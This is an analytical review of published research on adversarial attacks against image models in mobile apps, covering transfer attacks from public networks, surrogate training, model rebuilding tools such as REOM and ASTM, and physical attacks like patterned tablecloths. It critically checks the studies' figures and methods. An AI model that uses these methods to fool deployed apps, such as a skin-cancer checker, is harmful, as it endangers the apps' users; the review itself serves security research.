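| Image classification | SqueezeNet | 1 |
| Object detection | COCO SSD MobileNetV1 | 9 |
| Object detection | Google Mobile Object Localizer | 2 |
| Image segmentation (outlining objects) | DeepLabv3 | 7 |
| Pose estimation | PoseNet | 1 |

None of the app models for text or speech closely resembled a public one.

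Only 6 of the 43 models had a parametric similarity above 95%, the level the researchers take as a sign of feature extraction. Most developers therefore seem to have retrained at least some of the copied layers, although the measure may exaggerate how much those layers changed. An attack that works only after feature extraction would fail on most of these apps.

### Computing the attack on the public model

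The attacker first compares the app's model with every public model and picks the most similar one, provided that the structural similarity is above 80%. The attacker then uses this public model's gradients to compute adversarial examples, and finally feeds these altered pictures to the app's model.

The attack relies on the layers the two models share. If an altered picture disrupts the features the public network extracts, it should also disrupt them in the app's model, so the app's new classifier receives misleading features. The effect may be weaker if the developer has retrained the shared layers.

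Many of the apps' labels don't exist in the public model. A network trained on ImageNet, for instance, has no output for melanoma. This is a problem for attacks like FGSM, which need the picture's correct label. An attacker could use whatever label the public model gives the original picture, since the aim is only to change the features. The researchers don't discuss the problem or specify what they did.

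The researchers call their method a "targeted attack" because they choose the public model to suit the victim. The term usually means forcing a particular wrong answer, but in this test they counted any wrong answer as a success. For comparison, they ran "blind" attacks, using randomly chosen public models as surrogates.

### Ten apps and eleven algorithms

The researchers chose ten of the 21 models derived from MobileNetV1 or V2. For each one, they collected ten pictures from the internet that suited the model's task and altered them with 11 algorithms. An attack counted only if two researchers judged its changes to be invisible.

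That makes 1,100 combinations of picture and algorithm. The models gave a wrong answer in 23% of them when the surrogate was the matching public model, compared with 7% when it was random. The table shows each model's average over the 11 algorithms, in order of similarity to its public model:

| App | What the model identifies | Similarity | Success rate, matching surrogate | Success rate, random surrogate |
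|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh Fruits | Spoiled fruit | 29.79% | 4% | 0% |
| Tencent Map | Traffic conditions | 44.97% | 7% | 0% |
| iQIYI | Actors | 45.55% | 8% | 0% |
| Baidu Image | Flowers | 46.61% | 10% | 0% |
| Taobao | Products | 47.02% | 12% | 0% |
| Image Checker | ImageNet classes | 48.03% | 26% | 0% |
| QQ Browser | Plants | 74.96% | 27% | 15% |
| Bei Ke | Scenes | 81.27% | 28% | 2% |
| My Pokemon | Pokémon characters | 96.67% | 45% | 20% |
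| Palm Doctor | Skin cancers | 98.46% | 57% | 31% |

The paper doesn't specify which kind of similarity these figures measure. They must measure parametric similarity, because the test included only models with a structural similarity above 80%, and seven of the figures are lower.

According to the abstract, the attack succeeded on all ten apps. This is true only in the sense that each model made at least one mistake. The model in Fresh Fruits gave 4 wrong answers in 110 attempts. (The text puts the lowest average success rate at 8%, but the paper's own table has 4%.)

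The researchers also report that the matching surrogate did at least as well as the random one in 99% of the 110 pairings of model and algorithm. It did better in 71 pairings and worse in one. The two tied in the other 38, often because neither caused any errors.

### Which algorithms transferred

The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the choice of surrogate. With the matching surrogate, FGSM succeeded in 27% of attempts. The basic iterative method, a multi-step version of FGSM, succeeded in 39% when it limited the change to each colour value separately, but in 17% when it limited the total change to the picture.

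Three algorithms barely worked. DeepFool and DDN each succeeded 9% of the time and the boundary attack 8%, compared with 6% for each with a random surrogate. All three search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so their altered pictures only just cross its decision boundary, and a slightly different model may still classify them correctly.

The most successful algorithm was the "inversion attack", at 40%, but it's unclear what this algorithm did. Huang, Hu and Chen describe it in one part of the paper as a way of extracting information about training data, and in another as using gradients to revise pictures repeatedly. All 11 of their algorithms have counterparts in Foolbox, a public software library that Huang and Chen used in 2022. Foolbox's inversion attack turns a picture into its negative. A negative looks the same whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so this version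 should not have produced such different results for matching and random surrogates (40% and 7%). Without this algorithm, the overall averages would be little different, at 21% and 7%.

### Pictures the models may have got wrong anyway

With random surrogates, the Pokémon model misclassified two of its ten pictures under every algorithm. The skin cancer model misclassified three under ten of the algorithms and four under the eleventh. Such different methods would be unlikely to have almost the same effect, so the models may have misclassified these pictures before anyone altered them.

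The results with matching surrogates fit this explanation. Even the weakest algorithms caused at least two errors in the Pokémon model and at least three in the skin cancer model. The plant model in QQ Browser shows the same pattern with one picture.

Huang, Hu and Chen don't report how accurate the models were on unaltered pictures. They define an adversarial example as an altered picture whose original the model classifies correctly, but they describe their test pictures as random and don't mention checking whether the models classified them correctly. In their 2022 study, Huang and Chen used only pictures that the model had classified correctly.

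Errors on unaltered pictures would not be surprising. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured the accuracy of app models on such pictures and found it to be between about 65% and 90%, an error rate of roughly 10% to 35%.

If the three models did misclassify six pictures from the start, those pictures account for 66 of the 74 successes with random surrogates and 66 of the 248 with matching ones. Without them, the success rate falls from 23% to 17.6% for matching surrogates and from 7% to 0.8% for random ones. The attack would then be weaker than reported, but choosing the right public model would matter far more.

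Another possibility is that the models' confidence on these six pictures was so low that almost any change would have altered the answer. Testing the unaltered pictures would have settled the question.

### Similarity and success

The researchers found a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) between a model's similarity to its public model and the attack's success rate. The ten models rank in the same order by similarity as by success rate. This would be very unlikely if the two were unrelated, although some neighbours in the ranking are only one or two errors apart.

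The correlation falls to 0.89 without the six doubtful pictures. Subtracting each model's success rate with random surrogates from its rate with the matching surrogate lowers the correlation to 0.77. The relationship is therefore fairly robust, but the two most similar models, which had the highest success rates, also had most of the doubtful pictures.

Similarity doesn't explain all the differences between models. Five models had similarities between 44.97% and 48.03%, but attack success rates against them ranged from 7% to 26%. The 26% rate was for the model in Image Checker, and it was about as high as the rates for the models in QQ Browser and Bei Ke, which were much more similar to their public models. Image Checker's model sorts pictures into ImageNet's own classes and has the same file name as Google's public quantized MobileNetV1, so its developer may not have retrained it. If so,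 its 48% similarity may reflect a difference between two versions of the public model.

Quantization could also have affected the results, because Deng and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed on unquantized models transfer poorly to quantized ones. Three of the ten models, those in Taobao, Image Checker and Bei Ke, have "quant" or "8bit" in their file names. The average attack success rate against them was 22%, close to the overall average, so this small sample shows no clear effect.

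### How far the results apply

Ten pictures per model is a very small sample. If an algorithm fools a model with three pictures out of ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Using 11 algorithms doesn't solve this problem, because they all altered the same ten pictures. Huang, Hu and Chen explain that they limited the test because finding suitable pictures took so much work.

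They also say that success rises slowly between similarities of 50% and 80% and quickly below and above that range. Only one of their models falls within the range, so the data can't establish the shape of the curve.

All ten models came from the MobileNet family, so the results may not apply to the Inception or SqueezeNet classifiers that the researchers found, or to models for other tasks. The random surrogates were also a weak baseline. The paper doesn't identify them, and some may have had little in common with MobileNet. An attacker who knew nothing about a particular app could do better by always guessing MobileNet, the right family for 21 of the 43 adapted models. The test doesn't show how much more an attacker gains by finding the exact public model than by making that guess.

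Huang, Hu and Chen advise developers to change the structure and weights of a public model as much as possible. Their advice fits the correlation, but the ten models also differed in their tasks, labels and pictures, and any of these could have affected the success rate. To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers would have to adapt the same public model in several ways and attack each version with the same pictures. Huang and Chen did this in 2022, using the 2021 attack as a baseline for a new one. Zhou and colleagues later criticised both attacks because they depend on a surrogate that closely resembles the victim, and such a surrogate is often hard to find.

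## What happens when model structure and tuning vary

A method that works on one app may fail on another whose developer chose a different public network or retrained more of it. Huang and Chen's main criticism of earlier research was that most studies of theft, backdoors and robustness offered only "universal methods", which ignore the structure and weights of the particular model. In their view, such methods perform poorly when models differ in structure and tuning.

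The paper cites one study of each kind: the survey by Sun and colleagues for theft, DeepPayload for backdoors, and the 2021 test by Huang, Hu and Chen for robustness. Its experiments include only the 2021 robustness attack for comparison, so it has no measurements to support its criticism of theft and backdoor methods. The criticism also doesn't fit how those methods work, since neither copying a file nor adding DeepPayload's second network depends on how the developer tuned the model.

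The criticism is more plausible for adversarial examples, because the 2021 attack computed them on a public model whose weights could differ from the app's.

### Why tuning weakens the attack

Suppose a model scores a picture with a weighted sum of three inputs. The public version has the weights (3, 1, −2), and a developer's tuning changes them to (3, −1, 2). An attacker who has only the public version wants to lower the score without changing any input by more than e, so the attacker subtracts e from the two inputs with positive public weights and adds e to the third.

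| Input | Change | Effect on public score | Effect on tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −e | −3e | −3e |
| Second | −e | −e | +e |
| Third | +e | −2e | +2e |
| Total | | −6e | 0 |

The public score falls by 6e, but the tuned score stays the same. An attacker who knew the new weights could lower the tuned score by 6e too, by changing the second and third inputs in the opposite direction, so the unchanged score isn't evidence that tuning made the model more robust.

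Milder tuning gives less protection. If the new weights were (3, 0.5, −1.5), every sign would stay the same and the attacker's original change would still lower the score by 5e.

The final layer of a real classifier also computes weighted sums, but of features instead of colour values. In feature extraction, the developer retrains only this layer. The new layer may weight the features quite differently from the public one, so an attack computed on the complete public model can fail even though the other layers are unchanged.

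### Earlier attacks on adapted models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, adapted public models to four image tasks and computed adversarial examples on the public models with a strong standard method by Carlini and Wagner. Fewer than 0.3% of these images fooled the adapted models, although two of the four adapted models had new weights only in the final layer.

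Wang and colleagues then tried an attack that ignores the public classifier. Suppose the attacker wants a face recognition system to take person A for person B. The attacker runs a picture of B through the first K layers of the public model and records the output. The attacker then makes small changes to a picture of A until it produces nearly the same output at layer K:

$$\min_{x'} \; D\big(T_K(x'),\, T_K(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x_s) < P$$

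Here $x_s$ is the picture of A, $x_t$ is the picture of B, and $x'$ is the altered picture. $T_K$ gives the output of layer K, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. The function d measures how different the altered picture looks from the original, and P is the largest difference allowed.

If the victim model has the same first K layers, and their output for the altered picture perfectly matches their output for the picture of B, the later layers receive the same input for both. The model must then classify the altered picture as B, whatever weights the later layers have. In practice the match is imperfect because the attacker can change the picture only slightly.

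Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pictures per task:

| Task | Public network | Layers frozen | Attacker's chosen answer | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ResNet50 | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack was less successful on models with more retrained layers. The tasks, networks and permitted changes also varied, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. A second test provides better evidence because the researchers attacked different layers of the same model. With traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last one frozen. With faces, the success rate for forcing a chosen answer was at least 88.4% at layers 13 to 15 but no more than 1.2% at layer 10 and below. Knowing which layers the developer froze therefore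 helped the attacker considerably.

A developer can't always retrain more layers to make a model safer, because doing so can reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues retrained every layer of the face model, its accuracy fell from 98.55% to 75.85% because they had few pictures of each person. Retraining every layer of the flower model, however, raised its accuracy from 43.63% to 95.59%.

Huang and Chen state that this attack and the one in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) work only on models tuned by feature extraction. The traffic-sign result contradicts this, at least for an attacker who accepts any wrong answer, because the developer had retrained six of the model's 16 layers.

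Ji and colleagues' results contradict it more directly. Their attacker changes a public model before the developer downloads it, so that one particular input, such as a photograph of one patient's skin, later gets the attacker's chosen answer. This is closer to a backdoor than to an adversarial example. They tested the attack mainly on systems with all layers retrained, and at the best settings it succeeded on 96% to 98% of the chosen inputs in the skin cancer, speech and face tests. In the speech test, freezing the copied layers raised success only from 96% to 100%. They found that changing a middle layer works best for the attacker, because retraining tends to overwrite changes near the output.

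*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) assumes an attacker who has the public model but no pictures of the people the adapted model recognises. Starting from a blank image, the attacker creates a picture that drives one of the 4,096 outputs of the second-to-last layer to an extreme value and keeps the others near zero. The new final layer multiplies this value by a different weight for each person, so the model picks the person with the largest weight. A model that recognised five people matched 87.82% of these pictures to one of them with more than 99% confidence.

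Success fell when Rezaei and Liu retrained more layers, but they judged the attack still effective. The pictures don't have to look like faces, so the attack is a way to deceive a login system rather than a test of small changes to an image. It is also easy to detect, because it aims for a value of 1,000 at that layer, while the largest value from an ordinary face was 47.22.

*Headless Horseman* (2020) also attacks the copied layers without access to the new classifier. The attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet18 network on pictures of everyday objects by over 40%. According to a survey by Rezaei and Liu, *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), attacks on copied layers can survive tuning because a model's earlier layers stay close to the public ones even if a developer retrains the whole model. In the linear example, this would be like ending up with (3, 0.5, −1.5) instead of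 (3, −1, 2).

Huang and Chen also object that the earlier attacks assume the attacker knows which public model the victim model was adapted from. But Wang and colleagues had developed a way to identify it by sending the victim model specially made pictures, which succeeded for all seven adapted models they tried. This method works only on models adapted by feature extraction. An attacker who has the model file can instead compare its layers with those of public models, which also works after fine-tuning.

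### A surrogate trained on part of the app's task

Huang and Chen's own attack replaces the public model with a surrogate that the attacker trains for each victim. Suppose the attacker wants a traffic-sign app to misread "no passing" signs:

1. The attacker finds the public model that the app's model came from and works out which layers the developer froze, using similarity measures like those in the 2021 study.
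2. The attacker reads the app's label file and collects pictures of "no passing" signs and of one other sign. The attacker runs them through the app's own model and keeps those that it classifies correctly.
3. The attacker downloads a trainable copy of the public model and gives it a new final layer that distinguishes only these two signs. The attacker freezes the same layers as the developer did and trains the rest.
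4. The attacker computes adversarial examples on this surrogate and gives them to the app's model.

The attacker has far fewer pictures than the developer had, so Huang and Chen add rotated and flipped copies. They also require the surrogate to be at least as accurate as the app's model on pictures held back from training.

The basic version of the attack uses an arbitrary second class, while the enhanced version uses the class that the app's model most often confuses with the first. In the paper's example, the model classified 532 pictures of "no passing" signs correctly and mistook 32 for one other sign, more than for any other sign listed. The two classes share some features, so a small change should be enough to move a picture out of the correct class. The class the model confuses most may differ from the one a person would choose. For bougainvillea, the researchers would have picked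 pelargonium, but the model most often mistook it for anthurium.

Huang and Chen needed a surrogate because they couldn't compute gradients on the app's own file. The surrogate also solves a problem with the 2021 attack, which used public models that often had no output for the class in question. But it only approximates the victim, because the attacker trains it on different pictures.

### Varying one thing at a time

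To test the attack under controlled conditions, Huang and Chen built their own victim models. In the standard set-up, they used feature extraction to adapt a MobileNetV2 to classify flowers, then attacked it with an algorithm they call clipping-aware noise (CAN). They then varied the public network, the data set, the number of retrained layers and the algorithm, one at a time. In each test they altered 50 pictures from a single class, all of which the victim had classified correctly. The old attack in the table is the one from 2021.

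| What varied | Setting | Old attack | New attack, basic | New attack, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public network | MobileNetV2 | 14% | 36% | 44% |
| Public network | InceptionV3 | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| Public network | ResNet50V2 | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| Data set | Everyday objects | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Data set | Traffic signs | 34% | 72% | 78% |
| Data set | Flowers | 14% | 38% | 48% |
| Algorithm | FGSM | 16% | 34% | 40% |
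| Algorithm | Carlini and Wagner | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Algorithm | CAN | 14% | 36% | 46% |

The basic new attack had at least twice the success rate of the old one in every row. Huang and Chen conclude that it works regardless of the public network, but it was three times as successful against MobileNetV2 as against InceptionV3. They suggest that more accurate models are more sensitive to small changes, but ResNet50V2 was much harder to fool than MobileNetV2 despite being nearly as accurate (82.45% compared with 86.08%).

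The data set mattered even more. The old attack did about as well on traffic signs as the basic new attack did on flowers. Huang and Chen attribute this to the signs being similar and so easier to confuse.

The algorithms being compared also changed the pictures by different amounts. Pictures altered by Carlini and Wagner's method looked almost identical to the originals, while the other two algorithms left faint marks that a careful viewer could see. Carlini and Wagner's method searches for a very small change, as do the algorithms that transferred worst in the 2021 test.

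The comparison of tuning methods bears most directly on the criticism of universal methods:

| Copied layers retrained | Old attack | New attack, basic | New attack, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (feature extraction) | 22% | 36% | 48% |
| 10 | 16% | 52% | 58% |
| 20 | 12% | 54% | 62% |
| 30 | 12% | 50% | 56% |
| 40 | 20% | 58% | 66% |
| 50 | 14% | 50% | 60% |
| 60 | 16% | 56% | 62% |

The old attack's success rate did not fall steadily as the developer retrained more layers, so tuning does not seem to be what defeated it. The rate was highest with feature extraction, at 22%, but Huang and Chen report only 14% for the same set-up in their other three comparisons. The average over the six fine-tuned models was 15%. The old attack therefore seems to have done poorly at every level of tuning, including none.

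This fits the linear example, in which a new final layer alone can stop the attack. Huang and Chen similarly attribute the old attack's poor results to the difference between the two models' tasks.

The new attack worked better on fine-tuned models than on models trained by feature extraction, the opposite of what we would expect if fine-tuning protected a model. Retraining on a small collection might make a model more sensitive to any change, but then the old attack should have improved too. Fine-tuning may also help the attack because it retrains more of the surrogate's layers, letting the surrogate adapt more closely to the two flowers.

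The researchers retrained at most 60 of the 154 copied layers, so more than half of each victim model was still identical to the public model. The experiment doesn't cover developers who retrain every layer.

### How strong the evidence is

Each test used only 50 pictures, so the success rates are imprecise. On MobileNetV2, the old attack fooled the model with 7 pictures (95% confidence interval about 7% to 26%) and the basic new attack with 18 (about 24% to 50%). A gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time if the two attacks were equally good. On InceptionV3, the counts were 2 (about 1% to 13%) and 6 (about 6% to 24%). These intervals overlap widely, so this result alone would not show that the new attack is better.

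The tests are more convincing together. In all 16 rows of the two tables, the basic attack beat the old one and the enhanced attack beat the basic one. But four rows used the same set-up, so there were only 13 different set-ups, and 11 of them were for attacks on bougainvillea. The results might differ for other flowers.

It is also unclear what the CAN algorithm did. Huang and Chen describe it as a white-box attack and cite a paper by Rauber and Bethge on how to rescale the changes made to a picture. In the Foolbox library, the attacks based on that paper add random noise, which doesn't depend on gradients. Such noise should fool the victim about equally often whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the large and consistent gaps in the tables suggest that Huang and Chen used something else. This matters because 11 of the 13 set-ups used CAN. The FGSM test avoids the problem because FGSM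 uses gradients. In that test, the old attack fooled the model with 8 pictures, the basic new attack with 17 and the enhanced one with 20.

The new attack also uses information that the old one doesn't. The attacker reads the app's labels, collects pictures for its task and checks them against the app's model. The improvement could come from identifying the right public network and frozen layers, as Huang and Chen intend, or just from training on pictures of the right flower. They could have separated the two by training a two-class surrogate from the wrong public network, or with the wrong layers frozen, but they report no such test. The experiments therefore show that a surrogate trained for the app's task is better than an unmodified public model, but not how much of the benefit comes from knowing how the developer tuned the app's model.

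Huang and Chen did not compare their attack with one that needs no public model and uses only the victim model's outputs. They note that such attacks usually have a limited number of queries. That limit applies to a model on a server, but an attacker who has the model file can query it as often as they like.

Rezaei and Liu tested an attack of this kind, called ZOO, on their face recognition model. It reached 76.12% but needed about a million queries, which would take less than three hours on a phone that processes a picture in 10 milliseconds. *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* describes another approach, in which the attacker trains a substitute model without knowing the victim model's structure or weights. It reports an average success rate of 66.60% on ten popular apps. Neither figure is directly comparable with Huang and Chen's, because the models and pictures differed,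 but both are high enough that a direct comparison would have been worthwhile.

### The trial on 53 apps

Huang and Chen then looked for real targets among 63,112 apps from Google Play. They found TFLite models in 394 of them, but 280 of these apps contained only Google's unmodified Mobile Vision models. Of the remaining 114 apps, 53 contained a model adapted from a public one. The attack succeeded on 38 of the 53, or 71.7%.

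The researchers counted an app as successfully attacked if the altered pictures fooled it and people didn't notice the changes. They don't specify how many pictures had to work. The 71.7% is therefore a share of apps, not pictures, and can't be compared with the laboratory success rates. The researchers also don't report how many of the 53 apps the old attack would have fooled.

Only 26 of the 53 apps used classifiers, which assign a label to a whole image. The others located objects, outlined them or estimated a person's pose. At least 12 of the 38 successes must therefore have involved these other types. The paper describes its method only for classifiers and doesn't explain how the researchers adapted it for the other types.

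Huang and Chen give two reasons for the 15 failures, neither of which concerns the model's structure or tuning. They don't say how many apps each reason accounts for. Some apps had no label file, so the researchers couldn't choose a class to attack. For rare tasks, such as recognising prostate cancer, they couldn't find enough pictures to train a good surrogate. Both problems arise because the new attack needs extra information, and the 2021 attack would not have faced either.

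The paper describes three apps in detail. It gives the old attack's results only indirectly, as a percentage or multiple by which the new attack was better:

| App | Tuning | Class attacked | New attack | Old attack, as implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | All layers retrained | Melanoma | 47 of 50 (94%) | 60% |
| Traffic signs | Feature extraction | Stop sign | 38 of 50 (76%) | 23% or 33% |
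| Banknotes | Top 28 layers retrained | 500 rupees | 28 of 50 (56%) | 23% |

For the banknote app, the paper reports a success rate for the new attack that is 143.48% higher than the old one's, which implies that the old attack reached 23%. That would be 11.5 pictures out of 50, and 23% is also the average success rate that Huang, Hu and Chen reported for their ten apps in 2021. Huang and Chen therefore seem to have used this average instead of running the old attack on the banknote app. They may have done the same for the traffic-sign app, where they call the new attack "2.3 times better". This implies an old rate of 23% if it means 230% higher, or 33% if it means 2.3 times as high.

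The figure for the skin cancer app corresponds to a whole number of pictures, 30 out of 50, so the researchers may have run the old attack on this app. If so, a fully retrained model was more vulnerable to the old attack than any of the laboratory models, which had most of their layers frozen. The app's weights may still have been close to the public ones, because the parametric similarity measure doesn't show how far they moved. The app also had only a few classes, and the old attack may have worked better because they were easy to confuse.

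Across the three apps, the new attack's success did not consistently rise or fall with the amount of retraining. It was highest for the fully retrained model and lowest for the partly retrained one, but the apps also differ in their tasks and images.

In the examples, the traffic-sign app took an altered stop sign for a speed limit, and the banknote app read out 2,000 rupees for a 500-rupee note. The attacker doesn't control which wrong answer the app gives. The surrogates had learned to distinguish the stop sign from a "do not overtake" sign and the 500-rupee note from a 100-rupee note, but the apps didn't answer "do not overtake" or 100 rupees.

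In the skin app, the altered picture of a melanoma scored 66% for "not recognized" and 19% for melanoma. The app then told the user, "You have healthy skin." This dangerous message came from the developer's decision to treat an unrecognised picture as a sign of healthy skin, not from the model's classification. A blurred photograph might produce the same message without any attack.

Huang and Chen also adapted their tools to PyTorch Mobile and fooled two randomly chosen apps that use it. One app names obstacles for people with impaired sight, and its developer used feature extraction. The other identifies crop diseases with an InceptionV3 model whose top 20 layers the developer retrained. The paper shows one altered picture for each app but gives no success rates.

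## Attacks that need no known pre-trained model

In the 2021 robustness test, the model in Fresh Fruits, an app that spots spoiled fruit, misclassified only 4 of 110 altered pictures. Either the model was hard to fool, or the public network was a poor surrogate for it. Later researchers attacked models without a matching public network. Some rebuilt the app's own model in a form that let them compute gradients, some trained a surrogate on the model's outputs, and others attacked through another part of the app.

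### Rebuilding the app's own model

Zhou and colleagues based their converter, REOM, on ONNX, an open format for moving models between frameworks. Public tools can convert a TFLite file to ONNX, and then to a PyTorch model that supplies gradients. This chain failed on 228 of the 244 app models, largely because TFLite files contain features designed for fast inference on phones. REOM repairs the ONNX file before converting it to PyTorch.

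The most common problem, with 156 cases, came from features such as quantized weights. The converted file contained an extra operation that turned each stored whole number back into a decimal whenever the model ran, and PyTorch couldn't process this arrangement. REOM does the calculation once in advance, saves the results as ordinary weights, and deletes the extra operation.

In another 100 cases, the model used an operation with no trainable counterpart, such as converting a layer's output to a whole number from 0 to 255. REOM replaces this conversion with a division, an addition and a limit on the range. It leaves out the rounding, which makes the gradient useful to an attacker. With rounding, the gradient would almost always be zero, because a rounded number usually stays the same when the input changes slightly.

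The hardest 24 cases involved operations that other frameworks don't support, either because a developer wrote them or because TFLite no longer uses them. REOM searches for the supported operation with the most similar name and accepts it if the outputs nearly match on 100 random inputs. It found a match in 6 cases, and the other 18 were its only failures. With a much looser test, REOM would have converted every model, but some of the converted models might not have behaved like the originals.

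The 244 models came from 173,905 Google Play apps released in 2021 and 2022. Zhou and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates. If the 244 models included as many copies of Google's own models as Huang and Chen's 2022 collection did, the 92.6% conversion rate includes repeated conversions of the same models.

REOM also converted 9 of 10 models in Caffe2, an older format from Facebook, compared with 2 for the existing tools. REOM works only if a tool can first convert the model to an ONNX file. Zhou and colleagues expected difficulty with models compiled by TVM. *NeuroDeX* and *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues) address this problem by reconstructing networks from compiled programs.

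### Why lost precision does not stop the attack

Quantization permanently discards part of each weight. For this reason, Deng and colleagues in 2022 described turning a TFLite file back into a TensorFlow model as impossible so far. But the attacker doesn't need the missing digits, because the app doesn't use them either. If rounding has changed a weight from 0.108 to 0.11, both the app and the rebuilt model calculate with 0.11.

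By then, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models*, had already rebuilt TFLite models with gradients. Their paper appeared in May 2022, a month after Huang and Chen's. The premise that attackers had to treat a TFLite file as a grey box was therefore out of date almost as soon as Huang and Chen published it. (Wei and colleagues later rebuilt app models in a similar way to add their BARWM backdoor.)

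### How much the real gradients help

Zhou and colleagues attacked nine image classifiers, some from the 2021 robustness study and the others from TensorFlow Hub. They computed adversarial examples on each rebuilt model and tried them on the original TFLite file. For comparison, they used a surrogate, a similar public network they had fine-tuned for the same task. They used 848 pictures for the fruit model and sampled 10,000 for each of the others. They attacked only the pictures that the model classified correctly.

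The table shows how often the original model gave a wrong answer under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats small gradient steps. The numbers 0.01 and 1.0 are the largest distances allowed between the original and altered pictures.

| Model | Rebuilt model, 0.01 | Rebuilt model, 1.0 | Surrogate, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 89.0% | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 99.9% | 41.4% |
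| Cassava diseases | 58.0% | 99.9% | 30.9% |
| Birds | 56.0% | 99.5% | 27.7% |
| Insects | 41.8% | 96.3% | 23.9% |
| Fruit | 2.9% | 99.6% | 4.0% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Plant diseases | 0.8% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 100% | 12.4% |

At a distance of 1.0, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on average with the rebuilt model and 17% with the surrogate. The gap was at least 58 percentage points for every model. Attacks meant to force one particular wrong answer succeeded 72% to 100% of the time with the rebuilt models and at most 11% of the time with the surrogates.

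The abstract's stronger claim, that success rose from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller, is based on the ImageNet model alone. The rebuilt model with the smaller change also did better than the surrogate with the larger one for plants, cassava diseases, birds and insects, but the surrogate did better for the other four models.

The changes at 0.01 may also be too small to matter outside a laboratory. Zhou and colleagues measure distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value, but they don't give the scale of those values. If the values run from 0 to 1 in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 0.01 spread evenly changes each value by less than a hundredth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, so saving the picture would erase the attack. At a distance of 1.0, the average change is about two-thirds of a step,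 so part of the attack could survive.

The fruit model in the table is probably the one from Fresh Fruits. If so, the success rate in 2021 was only 4% because the surrogate was poor, since using gradients from the model itself raised the rate to almost 100%. The correlation that Huang, Hu and Chen found between similarity and success may likewise reflect how well each public network stood in for the app's model more than how robust the apps were.

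### Rebuilding the surrounding code as well

Wu and colleagues wanted app stores to be able to test models automatically before listing an app. For these tests, a store would need the app's preprocessing as well as its model. In one example, an object detector gave a wrong result when they resized the picture to 256 by 256 pixels instead of 300 by 300.

The ASTM tool starts where the app calls the model. It traces the code backwards to collect every instruction that affects the input, and forwards to collect those that interpret the output. It then translates both parts into a program that runs on an ordinary computer.

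ASTM rebuilds the model in Keras. When a layer's settings are not explicit, it works them out from the layer's dimensions. For example, if a filter 3 pixels wide turns an input 224 pixels wide into an output 112 pixels wide, the filter must move about (224 − 3) / (112 − 1) = 1.99 pixels at a time, which ASTM rounds to 2. Half of the reconstructions took 17 seconds or less.

Wu and colleagues collected 800 distinct models from about 15,000 apps, mostly from Chinese stores. They tested 100 image-processing models that used TensorFlow or TFLite, with 20 pictures for each. They counted a classifier as vulnerable if PGD changed its answer for more than 60% of the pictures, and they used similar standards for other tasks. When each colour value could change by up to 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, 56 of the 100 models were vulnerable. With changes of up to 16, 78 were vulnerable.

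These are shares of models, so they can't be compared with Zhou and colleagues' success rates for pictures. Only 11 of the 100 models were classifiers, while 54 changed the style of a photograph. For a style model, "vulnerable" means its output looked very different after the attack, which is rarely a security problem. Wu and colleagues don't report how many models ASTM failed to convert, and they didn't try it on the 428 models that ran on companies' own software.

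They used the rebuilt models to design three attacks with physical objects:

- A patterned tablecloth raised one app's confidence that a knife was a hot dog from less than 1% to 97%.
- Paper tape on a road made a navigation app miss lane markings or identify them wrongly.
- A printed background lowered another app's confidence that it was looking at a receipt from 99% to 10%.

*TIM* (2024), a later version of the tool, also covers 100 commercial models and reports highly accurate reconstruction. According to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, 47% of those tested were potentially vulnerable. The review doesn't explain why this is lower than the 56% from 2022.

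### Training a surrogate on the model's answers

An attacker who cannot rebuild the model can still query it. In *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* (2021), Cao, Li and colleagues ran an app on their own equipment, with added code that passed images to the model and recorded its outputs. They trained a surrogate model using these outputs as labels, then used the surrogate to compute adversarial examples.

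Cao and colleagues tested the same ten apps as the 2021 robustness study but used far more pictures. Their attack's success rate ranged from 35% to 91% and averaged 66.60%. In eight of the ten apps, it was higher than that of the older attack, which uses a matching public network. The paper gives the average improvement as 27.63 in the abstract and 36.79 in the text. These figures are consistent if the first covers all ten apps and the second covers only those eight. In that case, the older attack's success rate was higher by an average of about nine points in the other two apps. Knowing the right public network can therefore still help an attacker more than having a large set of answers.

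Cao and colleagues also compared 16 networks as surrogates for the Fresh Fruits model. Each network had the same training pictures, and the researchers measured success on 2,657 others:

| Type of surrogate | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Small networks, including MobileNetV2 | 29.4% |
| ResNet | 35.3% |
| DenseNet | 37.8% |
| VGG | 51.4% |

The Fresh Fruits model is derived from a MobileNet, but the group that includes MobileNetV2 did worst. At least for this app, a surrogate didn't need a similar structure to be useful. Cao and colleagues suggest that large networks imitate the victim better because they have more weights to adjust. They report the same trend for other apps but don't give the figures.

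The attacker doesn't need a huge number of answers from the model either. On the flower model in Baidu Image, attacks using a surrogate trained on 367 pictures succeeded 28% of the time, and a surrogate trained on 687 pictures reached 86% accuracy. With more pictures, accuracy barely improved and attack success rose slowly.

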